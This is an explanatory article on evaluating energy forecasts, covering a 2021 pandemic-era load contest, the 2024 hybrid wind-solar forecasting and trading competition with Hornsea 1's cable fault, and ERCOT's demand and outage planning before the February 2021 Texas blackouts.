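| 0.5 | 3 MW | 23 MW | 50 MW |
| 0.9 | 0 | 27 MW | 90 MW |

During the contest, the winners noticed that load on 5 February had been unusually low for three years running, perhaps because of a local holiday, and lowered their forecast for that day by up to about 4%. Their models also used the load from a week earlier as an input, so for the following week's forecast they replaced the recorded load for 5 February with an estimate for a normal day. An automatic system without this step would have treated that day's low load as typical of a Friday.

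The winners also lost accuracy by changing their procedure several times during the 30 days, mostly based on results from the previous week or two. On 8 February, they relied on the single model that had done best the week before. Their final error was 10.84 MW, but it would have been 10.51 MW if they had kept their first procedure throughout.

A setting that works during a shock may fail later. In the French study, resetting the coefficients at the start of lockdown and allowing no drift afterwards was almost the best option, with errors of 2.8% and 1.6%. In the contest, the same approach was the worst option for three of the four models, probably because a filter without drift gives a day in April 2020 the same weight as a day in January 2021, so the strict lockdown still influenced forecasts for the following winter.

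Forecasting demand months ahead is also difficult because a drop may end before the date being forecast. *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024) describes a version of its model that was given the actual lockdown dates in hindsight. For France, this version estimated a 5.6-gigawatt drop in demand, but a model without those dates still had the lowest average error.

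### What thirty days could separate

The second- and third-place teams were 0.04 MW apart, and their prizes were $3,500 and $1,500. To judge which gaps between teams were meaningful, Farrokhabadi and colleagues used two methods to estimate how much the results would vary in a similar month.

The block bootstrap builds artificial months from the real one. The organisers drew 24-hour blocks at random, with repeats allowed, until they had a full month, then recomputed every team's skill. They did this 500 times. If one team's skill exceeded another's in nearly all the samples, the difference was probably not luck. They drew whole days because errors in neighbouring hours are alike, so a forecast that is too high at 9 a.m. is usually too high at 10. *Enhancing Energy System Models Using Better Load Forecasts* (2023) found this pattern clearly in four years of German operators' forecasts. Drawing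 single hours would treat the month as 720 independent observations, when the effective number is closer to 30. Even whole-day blocks may be too short, because a cold spell can push errors in one direction for a week.

The Diebold–Mariano test compares two forecasters directly. For each period t, take the difference dₜ between their absolute errors. With d̄ as the average over T periods,

DM = d̄ / √(V/T)

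where V is the variance of dₜ plus twice its covariances with nearby periods, which allows for errors that persist. If the forecasters are equally good, DM falls outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time. Suppose the daily difference between two teams has a standard deviation of 2 MW and the days are independent. A gap of 1 MW, like the one between first and second place, gives a DM of 2.7 after 30 days. A gap of 0.04 MW would need about 25 years of daily forecasts to reach 1.96.

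The organisers compared the teams using a bootstrap and a version of the Diebold–Mariano test that compares several forecasters at once. Both tests showed that the winners were better than everyone else, but neither gave solid grounds for separating second from third place. Nine teams clearly beat persistence in the bootstrap, but only five did in the Diebold–Mariano test, which could not distinguish the teams in sixth to tenth place from persistence.

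Neither method can account for conditions that did not occur in the 30 days. Resampling a winter month from one city only simulates other winter months in that city, without a heatwave or a new lockdown. Farrokhabadi and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasting methods had plenty of data from after the onset of COVID-19, and that nobody knows how they would perform in a different disruption.

### Earlier contests released data in blocks

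The best-known earlier contests in this field were the Global Energy Forecasting Competitions. The first, in 2012, had tracks for load and wind power. The 2014 contest required probabilistic forecasts of load, prices, wind power and solar power. It had 581 participants from 61 countries, according to Hong, Pinson and colleagues. The 2017 contest returned to load, with probabilistic forecasts at several levels of a grid.

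Farrokhabadi and colleagues note that all three competitions released data in blocks, so entrants could not use the previous day's load. Forecasters who have to predict a long block must rely on the effects of weather and the calendar, and cannot benefit from updating their models daily. In the 2021 competition, all the finishers whose methods the organisers summarise used data from recent days to retrain or update their models.

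Entrants in the 2014 contest could still adjust between rounds, because the load data came in 15 parts, one for each round. *A hybrid model of kernel density estimation and quantile regression* (Haben and Giasemidis, 2016) describes an entry that at first gave older observations less weight. *Global energy forecasting competition 2017* (Hong, Xie and Black, 2019) reports that the 2017 contest was the first in the series to ask for real-time forecasts of days that had not yet happened. This ruled out any use of later data, which the 2021 contest could prevent only by keeping the city secret. However, the 2017 contest still did not test daily correction.

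The two designs can favour different models. Generalized additive models (GAMs) were among the winning methods of 2014. In the 2021 contest, a GAM with coefficients from before the pandemic had an error of 22.7 MW, far worse than a persistence forecast. With daily updating, the same GAM had an error of 12.4 MW, close to that of the fourth-place entry.

### Monthly retraining in 2026

Some recent benchmarks include retraining in the test. In *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels*, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026) forecast the load of the German state of Baden-Württemberg for 2024 and 2025, four days ahead, with a new forecast every hour. They retrained their models every month on all earlier data. The best model, a standard Transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models), had an error 59.6% lower than persistence and 8.3% lower than the best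 model of any other type. A Transformer retrained only once a year did worse, both for the whole state and for 200 local power lines.

The benchmark also includes Chronos-2, a time-series foundation model, which is pretrained on many series and then applied to new ones without further training. It adapts only through the recent data it receives as input. With one week of past load it barely beat persistence, but with a month it did much better. For the state's load, it made large errors around holidays, forecasting too much load just before Christmas 2024 and missing the long weekend after Ascension Day. Extra inputs for school holidays and long weekends reduced its error, but the neural networks trained on the state's own data were still more accurate.

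Two years of data support finer distinctions than 30 days do. The gain is not proportional to the number of forecasts, about 17,500, because forecasts issued an hour apart share 95 of their 96 target hours. The errors are also lower than an operator could expect, because Hertel and colleagues used reconstructed weather for the state instead of weather forecasts and assumed that load readings arrive immediately. The test years contain no abrupt change like that of March 2020, so the benefit of retraining reflects gradual change. A model retrained on 1 March 2020 and monthly thereafter would have gone through the first two weeks of the French lockdown without an update.

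## A cable fault during the 2024 wind and solar forecasting competition

A wind farm's export cable failed 13 days before the planned start of the 2024 Hybrid Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition, but the organisers and teams learned of it only after the contest had begun. Entrants in the 2021 load contest, by contrast, had ten months of data from after the shock.

### Ninety days of live forecasts

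*The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (Browell, van der Meer and colleagues, 2025) describes the competition's design and results. Teams forecast the combined output of Hornsea 1, a 1.2-gigawatt (GW) offshore wind farm, and all the solar panels in East England, which have a capacity of about 2.4 GW. They submitted nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, by 09:20 UTC each day for the energy this portfolio would generate in each half-hour of the next day. They also submitted a bid, the amount of energy to sell in the day-ahead auction. The organisers ranked the forecasts by pinball score and the bids by total revenue.

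The contest ran live for 90 days, from 20 February to 19 May 2024. Teams could use any data they liked, because the outcomes had not happened yet. More than 170 teams registered, 66 submitted at least once and 24 finished. The teams that dropped out had typically done badly in the early stages, so the final ranking mostly covers teams that coped with a difficult start.

### Sixty-four outage notices

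The cable failed on 19 January. Ofgem's *Direction under Paragraph 9 of Amended Standard Condition E12-J4* (2024), a decision by the British energy regulator, attributes the failure to a badly designed clamp that could not handle periods of high load. Market rules require companies to publish notices of such outages. One notice from that month, which Ørsted (2024) later cancelled, listed 250 of one unit's 400 MW as unavailable and gave the reason as "Cable temp too high". Ørsted sponsored the contest and employed two of its seven organisers, but neither the organisers nor the teams were following the notices. The contest began on 1 February as planned, and when the organisers discovered the problem, they restarted it with forecasts for 20 February.

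Browell told teams on the contest's web page, *Hybrid Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition*, that the limit should end on 17 February and that they should check the notices for further reductions. The failed cable returned to service on 24 February, the fifth day of the restarted contest. By then the cable operator had found the same weakness in the other two cables. According to a second decision by Ofgem, the operator restricted both of them throughout the contest and took one out of service on 9 May for repair. Companies published 64 notices about Hornsea 1's export limit between the failure and the end of the contest.

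The fault changed the relation between weather and output, but only in strong wind. At full power, Hornsea 1 generates 600 megawatt-hours (MWh) in half an hour. If the cables can carry only 800 MW, the farm can deliver at most 400 MWh in that time, which reduces output at full power but not when the wind is only strong enough to generate 300 MWh. For a model whose only inputs are weather forecasts, this change is a concept shift. The historical data the organisers supplied ended on 18 January, the day before the failure, and contained no comparable period.

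### Capping one part of the total

A team with a separate wind forecast could correct it simply by replacing every quantile above the limit with the limit. For example, if the limit is 400 MWh and the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for a half-hour are 250, 350 and 450 MWh, the corrected quantiles are 250, 350 and 400 MWh. This correction is exact if the farm delivers whatever the wind allows up to the limit, because capping never changes the order of the possible outcomes.

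A forecast of the total cannot be corrected in this way. If a total of 600 MWh consists of 500 from wind and 100 from solar, the limit removes 100 MWh, but if it consists of 300 from each, the limit removes nothing. A team that forecast the total directly could cap the wind output in its historical data and retrain, but it would have to repeat this whenever the limit changed. Browell and colleagues report that such teams found it harder to adapt than teams that could adjust a wind forecast. Nine of the top ten teams forecast wind and solar separately.

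Data from before the fault gave little reason to prefer the separate design. Pu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Hybrid Strategy for Aggregated Probabilistic Forecasting and Energy Trading in HEFTCom2024*, describe the methods of GEB, a student team from Shanghai that placed fourth in forecasting. They compared both designs on data from February to August 2023. Forecasting the total directly gave a pinball score only 1.4% worse than combining separate forecasts, and its CRPS was better.

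GEB noticed that the farm's highest output usually stayed somewhat below the published capacity, so they multiplied the capacity by a factor between 0.9 and 1.0. The team refitted this factor to recent data and set it higher for the higher quantiles.

The organisers' benchmark did not account for the fault and scored 53.58 MWh, more than twice the winner's 22.18. Only two of the 24 finishers did worse. The organisers attribute this poor result to the cable, but the fault cannot fully explain it, because the benchmark came from the starter code in jbrowell's *Hybrid Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition*, a minimal example that used only part of the available data.

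The benchmark's failure also affected other teams, because the organisers used the benchmark's forecasts to fill in missed submissions. BridgeForCast, which placed fifth with 25.34 MWh, missed one day. If the benchmark's score that day was close to its average, the team would have scored about 25.0 without that score, enough to beat GEB's 25.16.

BridgeForCast also shows how much a slow start could hurt a team's overall score. It was 13th after a month but had the best forecasts of any team over the last two months. An average over the full 90 days combines how quickly a team adapted with how well it forecast afterwards, and BridgeForCast did much better on the second than the first.

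### The winning model chain

The winning team, SVK, consisted of three employees of the Swedish grid operator Svenska kraftnät. They used CatBoost, a gradient-boosting method that builds decision trees one after another, each reducing the errors left by the earlier ones. Their chain had four steps:

1. They trained separate wind and solar models on each of three weather forecasts: the German and American ones that the organisers supplied, and an ensemble from Norway's weather service. Each model produced all nine quantiles.
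2. They capped the wind quantiles at the capacity given in the outage notices.
3. For each target quantile, a linear quantile regression combined the 27 quantiles from the three models. If one weather forecast failed to arrive, the team filled the gap with predictions from the other models.
4. They added the wind and solar quantiles, with a small adjustment for the correlation between the two.

The adjustment is needed because the quantiles of a total generally differ from the sums of its components' quantiles. If wind and solar output each have a standard deviation of 50 MWh and vary independently, their total has a standard deviation of 71 MWh, whereas adding the quantiles implies 100 MWh. In practice, SVK found that its adjustment helped very little, and GEB improved its score by only 0.8% over plain addition when it computed the full distribution of the total from 101 quantiles of each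 component.

The additional weather forecast was more valuable, improving SVK's pinball score by 8% in tests on 2023 data. The models were otherwise close to standard, and the team tuned only the number of boosting steps. In *The HEFTCom2024 winning model*, Olauson, Viotti and Huss (2026) credit their success to the separate wind and solar models, the three weather sources, their handling of the cable fault and never missing a submission. The last two have little to do with how well a model learns from weather data. Most of the lower-ranked teams also used boosted trees and combined several models, so the choice of algorithm explains little of the ranking.

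### More solar panels than in the training data

While most teams worried about the cable, the portfolio's solar capacity was growing. Pu and colleagues report that capacity in East England had reached 2,741 MW by 19 February, 5% more than the 2,609 MW in the latest training data. Their models forecast too little solar power and missed the highest peaks. GEB's models were built on decision trees, which cannot extrapolate beyond their training data.

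Raising every forecast by 5% would have been the obvious remedy. GEB rejected it because the new panels were not spread evenly over the region and the capacity figures were imperfect. Instead, the team estimated a correction from recent errors. With q as the original forecast for a quantile, the corrected forecast is

q′ = β₁q + β₂q² + β₃q³

The formula has no constant term, so a forecast of zero at night stays zero. Each day GEB chose the three coefficients that minimised the pinball score on the data since 20 February, plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients. The penalty keeps the correction from fitting noise in a few days of data.

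The team later tested the correction on the days from 3 March onwards. Lower scores are better.

| Solar forecast | Pinball score (MWh) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 15.25 |
| Correction fitted once, on the first ten days | 14.06 |
| Correction refitted every day | 13.71 |

The first ten days provided about three quarters of the improvement, which is plausible because most of the change had happened before the contest began. But the test does not isolate the effect of the new panels, because the correction could also have removed other errors, such as a tendency to forecast too little power in spring. Applying the same correction to the spring of 2023, when capacity was within the range of the training data, would have shown how much of the gain came from such errors.

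GEB did not apply this kind of correction to wind. Changes in wind output were less regular, and wind data arrived a week late, compared with one day for solar. The team was still developing its method during the contest. The final version would have scored 24.29 MWh over the 90 days, against the 25.16 MWh the team scored live. That difference, between two versions of the same underlying method, is larger than the gap between third and fourth place.

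### Thirty-seven hours of negative prices

On 23 March Hornsea 1 stopped generating for seven hours because the wholesale price was negative, meaning that generators had to pay to deliver their power. No team predicted the shutdown. Similar shutdowns followed on 6, 7 and 13 April. Negative prices affected 37 hours of the contest in all, and no team reported a method for handling them.

These hours were less than 2% of the contest, but they could add substantially to a team's score. Suppose all nine wind quantiles are close to 300 MWh and the farm delivers nothing. The average penalty is then 150 MWh. If the penalty were that large in every affected half-hour, the shutdowns would add about 2.6 MWh to a team's final score, more than the 1.0 MWh between first and second place. Since no team handled the shutdowns, they probably changed the ranking very little. Ranking teams against one another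 can easily hide a weakness that all of them share.

Predicting the shutdowns would have required forecasting prices as well as weather, because submissions and the auction had the same deadline. A team could still have included the risk of a shutdown in its forecast. If the farm has a 30% chance of shutting down, the 10% and 20% quantiles of its output are zero, and the median equals the 29% quantile of what it would generate if it ran. Such a forecast is much wider than an ordinary one and would score worse on windy days when the farm kept running.

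### A biased forecast in second place

Browell and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for all teams that submitted on at least half the days. Most of the top five were well calibrated. The exception was UI BUD, a single forecaster from the turbine maker Vestas, who consistently forecast too much but still placed second with a score of 23.18 MWh. UI BUD had the best daytime score, 30.60 MWh against SVK's 30.88, but did worse than SVK at night, 15.74 against 13.48.

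A small bias only slightly worsens the pinball score or the root-mean-square error. If outcomes follow a normal distribution and a forecaster places the whole distribution too high by a quarter of its standard deviation, the outcome falls below the forecast median 60% of the time instead of 50%. This is easy to see in a reliability diagram, but it worsens the pinball score by only 3%. Twice the bias worsens the score by 12%. A forecaster with better information about the weather can therefore make up for a visible bias.

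Several other teams also forecast too much, especially at night, when all the output comes from wind. The organisers suspect that the export limit caused this. Teams that ignored the limit would show this pattern, but teams that capped their forecasts at it could show a milder version. If a team caps all quantiles from 50% upwards at 400 MWh, and the farm delivers 390 because it never quite reaches the published limit, the outcome falls below the forecast median every time, although the median is only 10 MWh too high. The diagram counts how often the outcome falls below each quantile, not how far below, so it would show a large bias where the pinball score shows almost none. A separate diagram for half-hours when the limit did not matter would help distinguish the two explanations.

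### From forecast skill to revenue

The trading track put a price on forecast errors. If a team sells x MWh in the day-ahead auction at price π_D and the portfolio then generates y, the difference is settled at the imbalance price π_S. The revenue for each half-hour is

R = xπ_D + (y − x)(π_S − 0.07(y − x))

The factor 0.07 represents the effect of a team's own surplus or shortfall on the imbalance price, which the organisers estimated from recent market data. Writing the bid as x = y + e, where e is the amount sold in excess of actual output, gives

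R = yπ_D − e(π_S − π_D) − 0.07e²

The last term makes large errors disproportionately expensive. An error of 100 MWh costs £700, and one of 200 MWh costs £2,800. The middle term depends on whether a team's errors resemble those of other forecasters in the market. If most of them expect too much wind, the system runs short of power and the imbalance price tends to rise above the day-ahead price. A team that made the same mistake must then buy at that higher price.

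This helps to explain why Rnt, which placed third in forecasting, placed second in trading. Its forecasts relied on the company's own AI weather model, which few others in the market used. Rnt mostly bid its median forecast, and its errors were on the profitable side of the price difference slightly more often than those of other teams that did the same.

A team can also deviate from its forecast deliberately. The best bid is

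x = y − (π_S − π_D)/0.14

If the portfolio will generate 500 MWh and the imbalance price will be £14 above the day-ahead price, the best bid is 400 MWh, which earns £700 more than a bid of 500 MWh. Nobody knows these prices in advance, but they follow a weak daily pattern. GEB used the average price difference at each time of day over the previous two months. This raised its revenue from £87.62 million to £88.00 million in a replay of the contest. The best of its more complex time-series models for prices gained only £0.14 million. SVK trained a model to predict the best bid directly.

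The table compares some teams' revenue with the £92.0 million that a team would have earned by bidding a perfect forecast of output.

| Team | Pinball score (MWh) | Revenue (£ million) | Shortfall from perfect forecast (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVK | 22.18 | 88.88 | 3.1 |
| UI BUD | 23.18 | 88.07 | 3.9 |
| Rnt | 24.64 | 88.29 | 3.7 |
| GEB | 25.16 | 88.18 | 3.8 |
| LSEG Power Team | 25.74 | 85.71 | 6.3 |
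| Ihubex | 29.22 | 87.64 | 4.4 |
| Benchmark | 53.58 | 82.23 | 9.8 |

The benchmark earned only 7% less than the winner, because most of the income depends on the weather, not the forecast. Its shortfall was three times the winner's, which is a better measure of what the poor forecasts cost.

Browell and colleagues fitted a line through the results of the better forecasters and found that each additional MWh of pinball score was associated with £0.18 million less revenue (95% confidence interval £0.11 to £0.25 million). They left out LSEG Power Team, whose revenue was about £2 million below that of teams with similar forecasts. The slope could overstate the value of improving a forecast, because it describes differences between teams and better forecasters may also be better traders. But a rough check gives a similar number. SVK's bidding strategy added more than £0.5 million, so bidding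 its median forecast would have earned less than £88.4 million. A perfect forecast would therefore have earned at least £3.6 million more than bidding the median, or £0.16 million for each MWh of SVK's 22 MWh pinball score.

Only SVK, GEB and Ihubex gained more than £0.5 million from strategic bidding. A forecast improvement of more than 10% would be needed to gain as much, based on the fitted slope. Strategic bidding also came with greater risk, since SVK and Ihubex had larger losses in their worst half-hours than most of the other leading teams.

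Perfect decisions would have earned £105.2 million, £13.2 million more than a perfect forecast of output. Earning that extra £13.2 million would have required knowing both prices exactly, but the imbalance price depends on errors across the whole market that are almost impossible to predict a day ahead. GEB's small gains suggest that traders could not have earned most of it. The contest left out the intraday market, where a real trader could respond to an outage notice published after the auction.

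### Testing the model or the system around it

Browell and colleagues call their failure to follow the outage notices an oversight, because any working forecaster would have known about them. Restarting the contest was fair to teams that had entered to compare forecasting methods. But the organisers had chosen a live format partly to encourage teams to prepare for unexpected events, and the restart removed the clearest example from the scores.

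The forecast of delivered energy was wrong because nobody had connected the notices to it. The model's estimate of how much the farm could generate from the weather was as good the day after the fault as the day before. A company that buys forecasts cares only about delivered energy, so it should score the whole system, including data feeds, manual corrections and the people who check them. That score is less useful to a researcher who wants to know which algorithm learns best from weather data, because it also depends on how closely the team followed the notices.

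Other failures in the contest also came from outside the models. Human error caused a period of poor forecasts from SVK in early May. Another team, ProbProfit, submitted an absurd value for the 40% quantile of one half-hour on 16 May. That number, out of 38,880, raised the team's average score from 29.47 MWh to 2.6 billion. ProbProfit's revenue was unaffected because its bid did not depend on that quantile. A check against the portfolio's maximum output would have caught the error.

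An evaluator could separate the two questions by comparing the time of each outage notice with the 09:20 deadline. Before a notice appears, a good forecast can only allow for a small chance of a sudden failure. After it appears, a forecast above the limit is a failure of the system. To assess the weather models alone, the evaluator could use half-hours in which the limit was unlikely to matter, chosen because the benchmark, which ignored the limit throughout, gave a 90% quantile below it. This is safer than choosing half-hours in which actual output stayed below the limit, which would favour forecasts that are too low, just as choosing record-hot days favours forecasts that are too warm. The organisers have published the notices and all the submissions needed for this, but it would work only at night, because the teams submitted forecasts of total output, and during the day the wind forecast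 cannot be separated from the solar forecast.

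## Texas in February 2021: demand beyond the planned extreme

In February 2021, cold weather disabled generators across Texas and raised the demand for heating. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 died, most of them from causes connected to the outages. These figures come from *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the report of an inquiry by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. The forecasts came from the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid in most of the state and can import only a little over 1,000 MW.

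### Four scenarios for the winter

In November 2020, ERCOT (2020) published its assessment of the coming winter. ERCOT expected demand to peak at 57,699 MW in average weather, and at 67,208 MW if the weather was as cold as in 2011. The winter demand record, set in January 2018, was 65,915 MW. ERCOT expected to have 82,513 MW of generation and imports available, and subtracted four combinations of demand and outages from that total.

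| Scenario | Demand | Outages at thermal plants | Deduction for low wind | Reserve left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected peak | 57,699 | 8,616 | 0 | 16,198 |
| Expected peak, very low wind | 57,699 | 8,616 | 5,279 | 10,919 |
| Extreme peak, typical outages | 67,208 | 9,413 | 0 | 5,892 |
| Extreme peak, extreme outages | 67,208 | 13,953 | 0 | 1,352 |

The reserve in the last row is already below 2,300 MW, the level at which ERCOT expected to declare an emergency. ERCOT still concluded that it had enough generation. NERC's *Winter Reliability Assessment* (2020) gave Texas a reserve margin of 49.8%, against a target of 13.75%. That margin is the excess of resources over expected demand, with no allowance for extreme demand or typical outages at thermal plants. On the same page, NERC also warned that emergency measures might be necessary if extreme demand and extreme outages coincided.

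### The last two weeks

The weather forecasts were good. On 28 January, 18 days before the blackouts, ERCOT's meteorologist warned that mid-February could be as cold as the 2011 event. From 8 February, ERCOT told power companies to review their fuel supplies and prepare their plants for freezing weather.

The load forecasts improved quickly as the cold approached. The table shows the forecast peak for 15 February, calculated from the percentage errors that FERC and NERC report.

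| Days ahead | Forecast peak (MW) | Error against estimated demand |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69,900 | −8.95% |
| 4 | 73,300 | −4.60% |
| 3 | 73,700 | −4.12% |
| 2 | 76,500 | −0.36% |
| 1 | 76,800 | −0.05% |

Even the demand forecast made five days ahead was above the extreme scenario for the whole winter, so ERCOT knew before the storm that demand would probably exceed that scenario.

Nobody had a comparable forecast of outages. Generator owners projected too optimistically what their plants could do in the cold. Across Texas and the neighbouring grids, 81% of the outages caused by freezing happened at temperatures above the minimum the owner said the plant was designed for.

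Load reached a record 69,871 MW at 8 p.m. on 14 February. Plants failed in rapid succession after midnight, and ERCOT ordered the first cuts at 1:20 a.m. The cuts peaked at 20,000 MW that evening and lasted nearly three days.

### Demand, outages and their combination

FERC and NERC estimated that demand would have peaked at 76,819 MW without power cuts, 9,611 MW above the extreme scenario. From the morning of 15 February to midday on 17 February, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was unavailable, about 20,000 MW more than in ERCOT's worst case. The next table shows the recalculated reserve, in gigawatts (GW), for each combination of demand and outages.

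| Outages | Expected demand (57.7) | Extreme scenario (67.2) | Estimated demand (76.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical (8.6, or 9.4 at an extreme peak) | 16.2 | 5.9 | −3.7 |
| Extreme scenario (14.0) | 10.9 | 1.4 | −8.3 |
| Average during the blackouts (34.0) | −9.2 | −18.7 | −28.3 |

The error in outages was more serious than the error in demand. The outages would have caused blackouts even at the peak of an ordinary winter. With typical outages, the error in demand would have left ERCOT only slightly short, and it could have covered most of the gap by calling on customers who had agreed to reduce their use. The −28.3 GW figure is rough because it combines the highest hour of demand with a two-day average of outages.

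The size of the outages also depends on how they are counted. In a later breakdown by cause, ERCOT (2021) used each plant's maximum rated output, and warned that this overstates the loss from wind and solar. By that method, a frozen 100 MW wind farm in West Texas counts as a loss of 100 MW, although ERCOT had expected only 19 MW from it in its winter assessment. Wind output averaged 3,100 MW during the cuts, with a low of about 500 MW. The average was about 4,000 MW less than expected but higher than in the low-wind scenario.

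### Demand that the meters missed

Once ERCOT cut customers off, its meters recorded how much electricity the grid delivered, not how much customers would have used. Statisticians call such data censored because they give only a lower limit on demand. According to ICF's *Winter Storms Wreak Havoc on ERCOT Grid* (2021), an early analysis by a consultancy, the gap between the day-ahead forecast and the load served reached 25 GW. If the forecast was 75 GW and the grid delivered 50 GW, an evaluator who treated the metered load as demand would conclude that the forecast was 50% too high. A model trained on those hours would wrongly predict that demand falls sharply in severe cold. Leaving the hours out avoids both mistakes but may remove the largest forecast errors from the record.

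Another option is to estimate the missing demand, as the inquiry did. The day-ahead forecast's error of −0.05% is then measured against an estimate, and if similar models produced both figures, their close agreement is weak evidence that the forecast was accurate. Lee and Dessler (2022), in *The Impact of Neglecting Climate Change and Variability on ERCOT's Forecasts*, put the peak at 82 GW. ERCOT told them that its own estimate was 76 GW, but has not published its method. RTO Insider cites an estimate of about 70 GW from an atmospheric scientist at Rice University. The day-ahead forecast was 6% below the 82 GW estimate and 10% above the 70 GW one. The lowest estimate is hard to believe, since demand had already reached 69.9 GW the evening before and the weather then got colder.

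That evening peak of 69,871 MW is the firmest evidence because it came before the cuts. The winter's true peak was at least that high, so the extreme scenario was too low whichever estimate is right. If a forecaster had issued a full distribution for the winter peak, an evaluator could compute the CRPS integral up to 69,871 MW and leave out the part above it, where the outcome is uncertain.

### Extending a load curve into the cold

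Estimates of the missing demand differ partly because a load model has to extrapolate. Suppose a grid's past winters never had a day below 0 °C. The table gives three invented curves for daily peak load, in GW, that fit those winters equally well.

| Mean temperature | Straight line | Steeper below 0 °C | Flat below −5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 5 °C | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 0 °C | 58 | 58 | 58 |
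| −5 °C | 64 | 68 | 64 |
| −10 °C | 70 | 78 | 64 |

Testing these curves on the past winters could not show which was more accurate, yet they differ by 14 GW at −10 °C. Both are physically plausible. Demand may rise faster in severe cold because heat pumps switch on auxiliary electric heaters, which FERC and NERC describe as a particular risk in southern states. Or it may level off once every heater is running continuously.

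Lee and Dessler fitted a curve for each winter relating load to temperature T with a linear term and a T^1.75 term, then converted daily average load to peak hourly load. Excluding 2021, their method reproduced past winter peaks with a typical error of 1.5 GW. But the coldest day of February 2021 was 3.4 °C colder than the coldest day of 2011, so that error is a poor guide to the error in their 82 GW estimate. They could not explain the 6 GW difference from ERCOT's estimate, but different extrapolations could easily produce it.

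AI weather models may be able to forecast a local temperature record by learning from hotter places. Using data from other places is riskier when forecasting electricity demand, because homes in colder states tend to have better insulation and different heating. FERC and NERC suggest building extreme scenarios only from winters with severe cold. This would keep mild winters from dominating the curve, but would leave very little data.

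### Cold as a common cause

The same cold that raised demand also froze equipment at power plants and gas wells. Gas production in Texas fell by as much as 70% from its January average, just as homes needed more gas for heating. The power cuts then made the shortage worse, because most gas facilities were not on the lists of critical customers, and some lost the electricity they needed to supply gas to power plants.

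A simple example shows how much a common cause matters. Suppose one winter in ten brings severe cold. In such a winter, demand and outages each have an 80% chance of exceeding their extreme scenarios. In any other winter, each has a 2% chance. Within each type of winter, the two are independent.

chance of either one = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 9.8%

chance of both, if treated as independent = 0.098² = 1.0%

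actual chance of both = 0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 6.4%

A planner who knew the probability of each event exactly, but multiplied the two as if the events were independent, would expect them together in about one winter in 100 instead of one in 16.

ERCOT combined extreme demand with extreme outages, but its outage figure came mostly from ordinary conditions. It used the 95th percentile of unplanned outages on weekday mornings over three winters, and added the gas shortages seen on one cold day in 2018. If only one morning in 100 is severely cold, even losing every plant on those mornings would barely change the 95th percentile, because other mornings make up most of the top 5%. Planners need the range of outages on severely cold mornings alone.

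ERCOT also left out the case of low wind combined with extreme demand and extreme outages. FERC and NERC calculate that this case would have shown a 3,927 MW deficit. Publishing that figure would have given a clearer warning, but it is far smaller than the 20,000 MW of cuts that followed. Underestimating demand and outages individually mattered more than leaving out their combination with low wind.

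California had a smaller planning failure six months earlier, when a heatwave across the western United States both raised demand and reduced supply, as the cold did in Texas. On 14 and 15 August 2020, the state's grid operator cut power to hundreds of thousands of customers for up to two and a half hours. The operator and two state agencies later found that the heat had exceeded the planning standard, which was based on average peak demand plus a margin of about 15%. Planners had also concentrated on the hour of highest demand, but the shortage came later, in the early evening, when solar output had fallen and people still needed air conditioning. Neighbouring states were hot too, so they had less power to spare.

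### Verifying a scenario that has no probability

ERCOT stated that its scenarios were "not intended to indicate the likelihood" of any outcome. No outcome can contradict such a scenario, because a peak of 77 GW is compatible with the statement that 67 GW is possible. An evaluator can still test the scenario's conditional claim that the weather of 2011 would produce a peak of 67,208 MW on the grid of 2020. After any winter, ERCOT could put the actual weather into the same model and compare the result with actual demand, much as New York's operator did during the pandemic. This was impossible for the coldest hours of February 2021 because power cuts kept consumption below demand.

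To test whether demand exceeds the scenario as often as expected, an evaluator needs a stated probability. FERC and NERC treat ERCOT's figure as a "90/10" forecast, one that demand has a 10% chance of exceeding. ERCOT also gave the 10% figure to Lee and Dessler by email, but Lee and Dessler estimate the chance for that winter at 19%. Distinguishing 10% from 19% would take about 80 winters, if the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing the difference.

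Estimated demand also exceeded the 90/10 forecasts of two neighbouring grid operators, the Southwest Power Pool and the southern region of MISO, by 5.7% and 4.8%. These two failures add less evidence than they seem to, because all three happened in the same storm. The 90/10 label was also misleading, because neither operator had estimated the probability from winter peaks. The Southwest Power Pool added about 5% to its expected peak, and MISO used the variability of summer peaks.

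The size of the miss is more informative than its occurrence. If winter peaks in Texas followed a normal distribution with a median of 57.7 GW and a 10% chance of exceeding 67.2 GW, the standard deviation would be 7.4 GW, and a peak of 76.8 GW would be a one-in-200-year event. Lee and Dessler estimate that cold as severe as that of 2021 comes about once in 55 years according to ERA5, or once in 87 according to a climate model. These estimates are uncertain, but they suggest that high peaks are more likely than a normal distribution implies. The second condition of tail calibration also concerns how far outcomes go beyond a threshold, which a single 90/10 figure does not specify.

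Lee and Dessler published probabilities of extreme winter demand, which an evaluator can score. They applied their load curve to simulated 2016–2025 temperatures from 39 climate-model runs. Demand peaked above 75 GW in about 5% of the simulated winters and exceeded ERCOT's best-case estimate of available power in 1.5%. These probabilities depend on extending the load curve into severe cold, but not on treating 2011 as the worst possible winter.

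### What changed after the blackouts

ERCOT's (2021) assessment for summer 2021 still based its high-demand case on the weather of 2011, but it also added three more extreme scenarios. Utility Dive reports that these were meant to restore trust. According to T&D World's *ERCOT Predicts Record Texas Electricity Demand for Summer*, they were meant to cover low-probability, high-impact situations similar to the February storm. Without a number, "low probability" is hard to test. One such event within a few years would be evidence against it, but nobody could say how strong, and several years without one would be only weak evidence for it.

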